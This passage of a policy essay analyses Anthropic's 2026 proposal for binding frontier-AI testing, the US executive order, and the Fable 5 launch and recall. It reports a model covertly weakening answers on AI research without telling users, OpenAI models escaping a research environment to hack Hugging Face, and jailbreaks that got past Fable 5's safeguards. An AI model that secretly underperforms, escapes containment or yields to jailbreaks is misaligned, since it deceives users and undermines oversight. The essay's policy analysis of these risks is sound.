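2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
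3. The developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access.

Under the framework, the government's 30 days would have come before the partners received Mythos Preview. Many news reports, including *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

Neither the order nor the White House's fact sheet mentions Mythos Preview or Anthropic. The clearest evidence linking the order to the model is Hassett's statement of 6 May, made while officials were still preparing the order. He said that future models should go through a process and reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", and added, "Mythos is the first" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The third step of the framework also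 resembles the negotiation that Anthropic and the government had just held over who should have Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview was only one of the order's causes. Insurance Journal reports that it led the administration to "accelerate existing efforts". The Commerce Department's testing centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by early May, and by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was adding to the pressure, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos Preview probably influenced the order's timing and focus on hacking more than the idea of government testing.

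The order is much weaker than Hassett's comparison with medicines suggested. A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order would hurt America's lead over China, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, praised the change because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early.

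Tech Policy Press points out that both versions of the order ruled out compulsory approval. In the final text, nothing in the section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Officials had treated Mythos Preview as a matter of national security but still rejected the power Amodei wanted them to have. He calls the order an incremental move towards a greater role for government and asks for more.

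Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The disclaimer offers limited protection against that, because it covers only one section of the order and doesn't change the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later, officials used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's newer models.

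## How the essay argues from the model to binding rules

The executive order of 2 June left testing voluntary and gave the government no new power to stop a release. Eight days later, Amodei called for testing to be compulsory and for the government to have that power. He begins his argument with a period when he thought such rules would have been a mistake.

### Why Anthropic first supported transparency rules

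Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed AI might one day escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. But nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A law written too early could force companies to follow pointless procedures without addressing the real danger.

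In a footnote he supports this with Anthropic's experience of its own voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. For this reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

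Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Such laws demanded fairly little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills, found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Illinois law goes beyond disclosure, though, by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

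Amodei expected disclosure to provide evidence for better-targeted laws later. In the essay, he treats Mythos Preview as that evidence, though he doesn't credit the transparency laws with producing it. The main findings came from Anthropic's own search of real software.

He then writes that "the risks are clearly here", although by his own account only the cyber risk had arrived. His reason for acting before the others arrive is that lawmaking is slow. If Congress waits for clear evidence about biology and then takes several years to act, the law may come years too late. That argument is reasonable, but it conflicts somewhat with his earlier one, that laws written before the evidence tend to miss their target. His proposal is a compromise that would make testing compulsory but leave most details of the tests to developers and outside evaluators.

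### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He bases his idea of a regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker must show the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency can also ground a design later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

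The comparison with an aircraft fits Mythos Preview imperfectly, because the danger comes from the wrong person using a model that works as intended, not from a malfunction. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #173* that nobody can cleanly separate offensive from defensive skill in a model that writes secure code. A cyber tester therefore has to judge who will have access and whether the safeguards will hold, as well as how skilled the model is.

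Aviation regulators also know much better what to measure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. She was writing about a rival plan that OpenAI published on 2 June, but Anthropic's plan covers the same risks.

Amodei doesn't expect the comparison to hold forever. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments may then need stricter rules than the ones he proposes. His example, in another footnote, is severe biological risk, the worst danger he describes. He doesn't say what the stricter rules would be or what finding should trigger them.

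### What Anthropic's framework would require

The essay sets out the rules in five short points. The details are in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside it.

The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion simple calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria every year, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

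These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to:

- publish a safety framework and certify every year that they follow it;
- publish a system card when they release a notably more capable model for general access;
- publish a risk report every six months on all the models they offer to outsiders, and on any much riskier ones they use internally;
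- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish a review;
- protect their models from theft, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

According to Anthropic's companion page, California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, but not regular risk reports or outside reviews. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

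Anthropic is less definite about the power to block. Amodei writes in the essay that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", while the framework offers "a range of options". In the approach it describes, an agency could act only in these cases:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
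3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Amodei also wants protection against "political favoritism". Anthropic's suggestions include barring the agency from acting on its own opinion of a risk, making it treat equally capable models alike, and requiring it to go to court for each remedy. Lawmakers could combine these limits as they liked or begin with a lighter version.

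However, the framework doesn't require the outside evaluator to finish before a model is released. This differs greatly from the FAA, which doesn't let a new airliner carry passengers until it has approved the design. OpenAI's plan has the opposite gap. Khan explains that a government centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A regulator modelled on the FAA would need both an evaluation before release and the power to act on the results.

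### From cyberattacks to biology and loss of control

Mythos Preview's hacking skill seems to have come from general progress, which is the best reason to extend its lesson to other risks. If general progress produced one dangerous ability that nobody had specifically trained for, it could produce others. That is a good reason to test for them, though it doesn't show that models already have them.

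Differences between biology and hacking weaken the inference. A model can write, test and correct an exploit entirely on a computer. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that building a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A model's success against Firefox is weak evidence that it could help with those steps.

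But defence is also slower in biology. In a July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei worried that capable models might quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. The cyber evidence could therefore make biological attacks seem both closer and less harmful than they are.

Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence about loss of control, because the essay cites it only for what it can do when a person asks. More direct evidence came in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

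This doesn't undermine the case for testing, since regulators would learn from tests whether a risk has arrived. Amodei argues this in his July post, writing that testing before release should settle such questions. Blocking a release needs more evidence, and under the framework a model's hacking skill could not justify blocking it as a biological danger. The evidence from Mythos Preview therefore only has to justify looking for the other risks. The lack of accepted tests for loss of control is a bigger problem, because an evaluator might wrongly reassure the public or block a safe model.

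The cyber case could also affect the politics of regulating other AI risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that a government willing to block models for their hacking ability might also forbid other hazardous work, such as fully automating AI development. This is a forecast about officials, not evidence of how large those hazards are.

### A temporary danger and permanent rules

If Anthropic is right that models like Mythos Preview will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, the cyber risk justifies holding such models back for a while, but it's less clear that the risk justifies a permanent system of testing and blocking. Anthropic proposes the yearly review and changes to the list of risks as knowledge improves, but no expiry date for the rules.

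One possible answer is that each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the dangerous period could restart with every generation. Another is that Amodei doesn't expect defenders to gain the same advantage in biology. The biological risk is the better reason for permanent rules, but Mythos Preview provides little evidence of that risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote in May, before Amodei's essay, doubt that restrictions can gain much time. They estimate that widely available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. To enforce a longer delay, they argue, governments would have to control open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and these controls would keep growing as new technologies arrived. But they accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

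They also call a government measure "extraordinary" if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's proposal clearly meets the second criterion and, for biology and loss of control, largely meets the first. It doesn't meet the third, because Congress would have to pass it and courts could review how an agency used it.

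Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such powers to say where they would stop. Anthropic's answer is fairly clear for now, since it names four risks and a short list of violations, but the passage on nuclear materials leaves the later limits open.

### Whether patching would do more

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help testing their systems, and experts to be rewarded for reporting flaws in more than tech companies' products. For biology, they suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would also work against attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

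Anthropic agrees with much of this, and the second half of its framework covers resilience. It proposes giving the national cybersecurity agency and its partners enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports, each in under seven days. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install patches at set intervals. Water utilities, rural power companies and regional hospitals would get engineers to help them, and grid operators could draw on a reserve of spare control equipment. Yet all five rules Amodei lists in the essay apply to AI developers.

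To address the danger that Mythos Preview actually demonstrated, repairing software deserves more money and attention than release tests do. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. A release test would not have repaired any of them, and they remain in the software for other models to find.

Testing is still useful even with faster patching. Anthropic notes that many of the most important defences take years to build, and some old devices will never receive a patch. Until the repairs are done, delaying the spread of a dangerous model by even a few months helps.

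Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to work together, while the president can act alone to pressure a few AI companies. This is a reason to worry that politicians who adopt Amodei's testing rules will feel they have dealt with the problem and leave the patching unfunded.

### Queues, small companies and China

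David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called a regulator of this kind "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted models would wait in "long queues" for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

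Sacks's worry about queues applies more to the FAA comparison than to the framework, which would not make developers wait for an agency's approval. If lawmakers did require a finished evaluation before each release, a regulator with too few experts could delay useful models, including ones that defenders need.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University object that compulsory tests would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, whereas Anthropic already does much of the required work. The essay they were responding to mentions only a compute threshold, but the framework's financial thresholds would exempt nearly all the groups they name.

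In an August post on X, Amodei replied similarly to the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies below $500 million.

The exemption doesn't fully answer the objection, because competition at the frontier comes from companies that will soon be too large to qualify for it. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the top tier, and those in Anthropic's plan could have the same effect. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, given what it now costs to develop a competitive model. Still, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can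 probably afford an outside evaluation.

The thresholds would also exempt a small company that trained a very dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make sense later, but a regulator would then have to test small developers' models to find out which ones the threshold covers.

### Restricting development instead of release

Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, thinks Amodei's rules apply too late in a model's life. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that Amodei's essay mentions loss of control without properly addressing it.

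Rules on release are the right place to start for cyberattacks by outsiders, because most attackers can't use a model before it is released. Amadori's point is stronger for loss of control, because a model can escape its developer's control before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before it was announced.

The framework only partly covers internal use. Developers would have to include much riskier internal models in their risk reports and protect them from theft, but the main remedy would be to stop further deployment. Amodei responds to calls for stronger measures by arguing that lawmakers should deal with the dangers emerging now and prepare to respond faster to new ones. That approach is hard to apply to a danger that may give little warning.

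### The rules applied to three models

Suppose the framework had been law well before April 2026 and all three models below had passed its compute threshold. Anthropic would also have been far above the revenue threshold. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put its annual revenue pace at $47 billion in May.

| Proposed rule | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
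| System card | No duty, because access was restricted | Unclear from the wording | Only if the law reaches the developer |
| Six-monthly risk report | Yes | Yes | Only if the law reaches the developer |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, perhaps after launch | Yes, perhaps after launch | Only if the law reaches the developer |
| Power to block or restrict | Probably no grounds | Possible after an adverse finding | No effect on downloaded copies |
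| Resilience measures | Help | Help | Help |

Whether the framework's rules would have covered Mythos Preview depends partly on whether giving a model to selected organisations counts as deploying it. Neither Amodei's essay nor Anthropic's framework defines the word, but the framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so restricted access to outsiders must count too. Risk reports would therefore have to cover Mythos Preview. The framework requires system cards only for models on "general access", so Anthropic would have been free not to publish the system card that supplied much of the early evidence about the model.

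A later U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deployment more clearly. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing would count as deployment because its members used Mythos Preview to search their own software, but giving the model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing would not.

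The outside evaluation would have made a limited difference, because the institute tested Mythos Preview anyway. Anthropic has said it already submits its models to American and British government testers before deployment. But a company can stop cooperating with voluntary tests. In September, Anthropic declined to give its latest model to a leading British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A legal duty would have guaranteed some independent review covering hacking, biology and loss of control, though not necessarily by a British institute.

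An evaluator would probably not have found grounds to block the model, since Anthropic had limited it to organisations meant to use it for defence. The largest practical change might have come from a less prominent rule, which would require anyone who receives a version with reduced safeguards to protect it from misuse and theft. Glasswing members would therefore have had a legal duty to keep their access secure.

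Mythos Preview is better evidence of the danger than of the need for binding rules, because Anthropic held the model back without any law requiring it to. The rules would matter more for a less cautious developer with a similar model.

Fable 5 was a general release, but a developer must publish a system card only if a model is materially more capable than any it has already deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Anthropic had already deployed Mythos Preview to a small group, and Fable 5 was roughly as capable and had safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic could therefore have argued that it didn't have to publish a system card for Fable 5. The counterargument is that limiting access to Mythos Preview was itself a safeguard, which Anthropic removed when it released Fable 5 to everyone. Lawmakers could close this loophole by requiring a system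 card for the first general release of any model at a new level of ability.

The power to block would have worked very differently from the order of 12 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted after Amazon discovered a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities. Under the limits Anthropic suggests, an agency could have acted on such a discovery only if the evaluator or the developer, rather than the agency itself, had found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might also have needed a court's approval, although a court could fast-track an urgent case.

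According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified a recall. Anthropic's framework would have given the company a formal way to make that argument, but the same procedure could delay a recall by days if a jailbreak really were dangerous.

A Chinese company could now plausibly publish an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

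The framework doesn't explain how an American agency would make a foreign developer comply. The agency might stop American companies from offering the model, but criminals could still download it. Amodei accepts this in his July post on Anthropic's website. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The power to reverse a release also wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

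Nathan Lambert warned in April against using Mythos Preview to justify limits on open-weight models. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalls similar alarms about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and argues that a broad restriction could weaken cybersecurity. The earlier alarms are a good reason for caution, but the alarm about Mythos Preview has more evidence behind it, because outside testers have since measured the model's ability to write exploits. Lambert's worry about defence is also sound, since AISLE and others use widely available models to find and repair flaws.

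Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, and limiting China's access to advanced chips. He writes that testing "would need to be global", with the Chinese government's cooperation. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. That reason is weaker for cyberattacks, since governments that break into foreign networks have a use for the same tools.

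## How the launch of 9 June and the order of 12 June shaped the reception

Amodei's essay appeared one day after Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on public sale and two days before the US government made the company withdraw it. Many people therefore judged his argument together with Anthropic's behaviour that week.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic writes that no company has strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview |
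| 28 May | Anthropic announces that it will release such models to all customers within weeks |
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing |
| 4 June | The Anthropic Institute publishes *When AI Builds Itself* |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | Anthropic apologises for a hidden limit in Fable 5, and Amodei publishes his essay |
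| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic (2026) announced the filing without giving a share price or the number of shares. The filing gave the company the option to sell shares to the public after the regulator's review. For the rest of June, news that made Anthropic's models look powerful or its conduct look reckless could affect what investors would pay.

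### How Anthropic came to trust its safeguards

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 28 May it reported "swift progress", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described the necessary safeguards as ones the company had "yet to develop". On 9 June Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

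The launch post mentions improvements over the past few months but doesn't explain what changed in that last week. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from 30 June, may partly explain this. In the month before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, so they may have finished the work between the two announcements.

Anthropic may also have accepted less precise safeguards than it wanted in order to make them strong. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. A week later it admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would stop some harmless requests.

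### What the safeguards did

Users get a notice whenever Fable 5's classifiers send a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover exploit writing and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one of its computers to the next. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, so at launch most requests in both fields went to Opus 4.8.

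Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only low-risk material. The company also began storing all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

As evidence that the safeguards worked, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and had found none. An unnamed partner sent harmful hacking requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers.

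The least reassuring result came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Real attackers would have more time, and they wouldn't limit themselves to single requests. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. "Robust enough" safeguards were therefore meant to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that the company could catch attackers before they did much damage.

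Many early complaints were that the safeguards blocked too much. The security researcher Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to get a user downgraded to the weaker one, according to The Context (2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Such blocking especially hinders defenders, the people Anthropic most wanted to help. Anthropic later relaxed the biology safeguards, but acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that professional biologists still couldn't use the model for research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker one.

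### The hidden limit on AI research

Another safeguard caused more anger. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers accused the company of sabotage within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else's. This looked especially bad because the Anthropic Institute had published a text five days earlier about models that might build better models by themselves.

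Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduces on his blog, Fable 5 would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8 from that week.

The apology came on 10 June, the day of Amodei's essay. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had already written that the hidden limit strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was criticizing the launch, but he also gave readers a reason to distrust whatever Anthropic proposed next.

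The episode is also relevant to Amodei's argument about transparency. Critics could object to the hidden limit because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, and their objections led the company to change the policy within about a day. Disclosure worked here because the people affected understood the problem and the company cared about their opinion. It is less likely to be enough when a developer is indifferent to criticism or the people at risk never read system cards.

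### A warning followed by a sale

Nolan pointed out in Fortune's launch report that Anthropic was selling a Mythos-class model after calling such models too dangerous for the public. She also mentioned the recent stock market filing. She didn't accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but it is easy to see why others would. The best evidence for that charge is the 2 June text, in which the company denied having adequate safeguards a week before it relied on them.

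Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards. The public also got a model with classifiers restricting access to its most dangerous abilities, rather than Mythos Preview. Amodei's essay asks governments to keep such models off the market only if they fail their tests.

The complaint is harder to answer when it is limited to who judged Fable 5's safeguards. American and British government testers had examined them before the launch, but Anthropic decided that they were good enough. A day later Amodei argued that companies shouldn't have the last word on that question. If he was right, the launch was an example of the problem he described. Anthropic could reply that no binding process existed yet, and that waiting for Congress might have taken years while competitors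 released similar models.

### Fear as marketing

Some critics think Anthropic uses fear to sell its models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this complaint in April, when Anthropic had announced only Mythos Preview. The launch post of 9 June is a good example, because in it Anthropic warns that people could use Fable 5's abilities to cause "serious damage" and also advertises Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

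But warnings can also be bad for business. Kahn reports that on a podcast in August, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres, and wanted him to present a more positive picture. Baker's complaint is almost the opposite of Altman's, but both could be right, since the same warning might impress a bank's security team and frighten voters.

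In the essay, Amodei had rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. In a long post on X on 15 August, he called the problem "a crisis of trust" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He argued that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only make people suspicious, while "actually curing cancer" would persuade them. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

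This is a good answer to Baker but not to Altman, because it doesn't address whether the warnings help Anthropic sell its models. They probably do with some customers. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't invalidate the results of those who did, such as Mozilla's engineers.

### Regulatory capture

The accusation that Anthropic wants rules to hold back its competitors predates Mythos Preview. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Amodei published a rebuttal that month, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation after Anthropic warned about a cyberattack that used AI. He told a senator, "You're being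 played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune.

The essay gave these critics a more ambitious proposal to attack. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors, and that Amodei's financial stake calls for some scepticism. The listing had made that stake more visible. But nearly everyone who understands frontier models well enough to propose rules has a stake of some kind, including the investors who oppose the rules.

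By July the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that these companies and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with one. The agreement among the three companies makes it less likely that Amodei's rules are a trick to beat OpenAI or Google, but it strengthens the worry that the rules would protect all three from newcomers.

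Amodei's August post was partly a reply to this charge. He pointed to the exemptions for smaller companies and to Anthropic's request that the government test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones, which would favour challengers. He also argued that regulation by a few powerful people and free distribution of AI were not the only options. Amodei wrote that courts, though they can seem elitist, protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, and that fair institutions could similarly limit the power of AI companies. In his view, AI concentrates power mainly because it needs so much computing capacity, and open-weight models only partly solve that problem.

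The comparison with courts works only if the institution is fair, and the events of June gave people reason to doubt that it would be. Sacks replied that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

The August argument had begun when Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later thanked another user for correcting the record, but added that many people believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public statements. The rumour's spread shows how little some investors trusted Amodei, but the rumour itself is not evidence of what he wants.

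### Rules that would bind Anthropic too

A more favourable reading is that Amodei proposed a power the government could use against his own company. He published the proposal the day after a major launch, when Anthropic had a lot to lose from a recall. Two days later the government forced one, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments". If Anthropic had asked for regulation only for show, it would probably have dropped the idea that evening.

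This counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. Under the limits Anthropic suggests for the power, an agency would have had trouble using it against Fable 5 over the jailbreak found that week. The proposal would expose Anthropic to some risk but also protect it from the kind of order it received.

### How much the dates mattered

Much of this criticism didn't depend on the June launch. Sacks, LeCun and Altman had made their accusations earlier, and Schneier had published his complaint about missing evidence on 8 June. Axios predicted new accusations of self-interest and scaremongering in its report on the essay, without mentioning Fable 5.

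Other coverage linked the essay to the launch or the order, and sometimes mixed up the models. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for binding FAA-style safety testing* (2026) connects the essay with that week's release of Mythos 5 and with the planned listing. It also says researchers had found that Mythos 5 could run complex cyberattacks by itself, but this appears to be the AI Security Institute's finding about Mythos Preview. Just Security quotes Amodei's passage on Mythos Preview, shortens the name to "Mythos" and then turns to the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the order didn't affect its other models, which presumably included Mythos Preview, but a reader of Just Security could easily conclude that the government had recalled the model Amodei cited.

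Amodei probably didn't write the essay as an advertisement for the launch. He thanks nine people for comments on drafts, so he must have started well before 9 June, though he was still revising it after 2 June, since he mentions that day's executive order. Anthropic may still have chosen the date for publicity, but that wouldn't change the evidence about Mythos Preview, which outsiders had gathered in April and May.

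The dates matter more for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards. On that question, the week between "yet to develop" and "robust enough" is more troubling than the day between the launch and the essay.

### How the government stopped the release

The order began with a discovery at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found.

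On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else, Herrera and Nolan report. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

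Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan take these details from The Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Amazon report may therefore have triggered a decision that part of the government already wanted.

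Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and nobody had objected. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Amodei called senior officials and argued that Amazon had found only a narrow gap in the safeguards.

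At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

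### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It wrote that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company argued that treating every such gap as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

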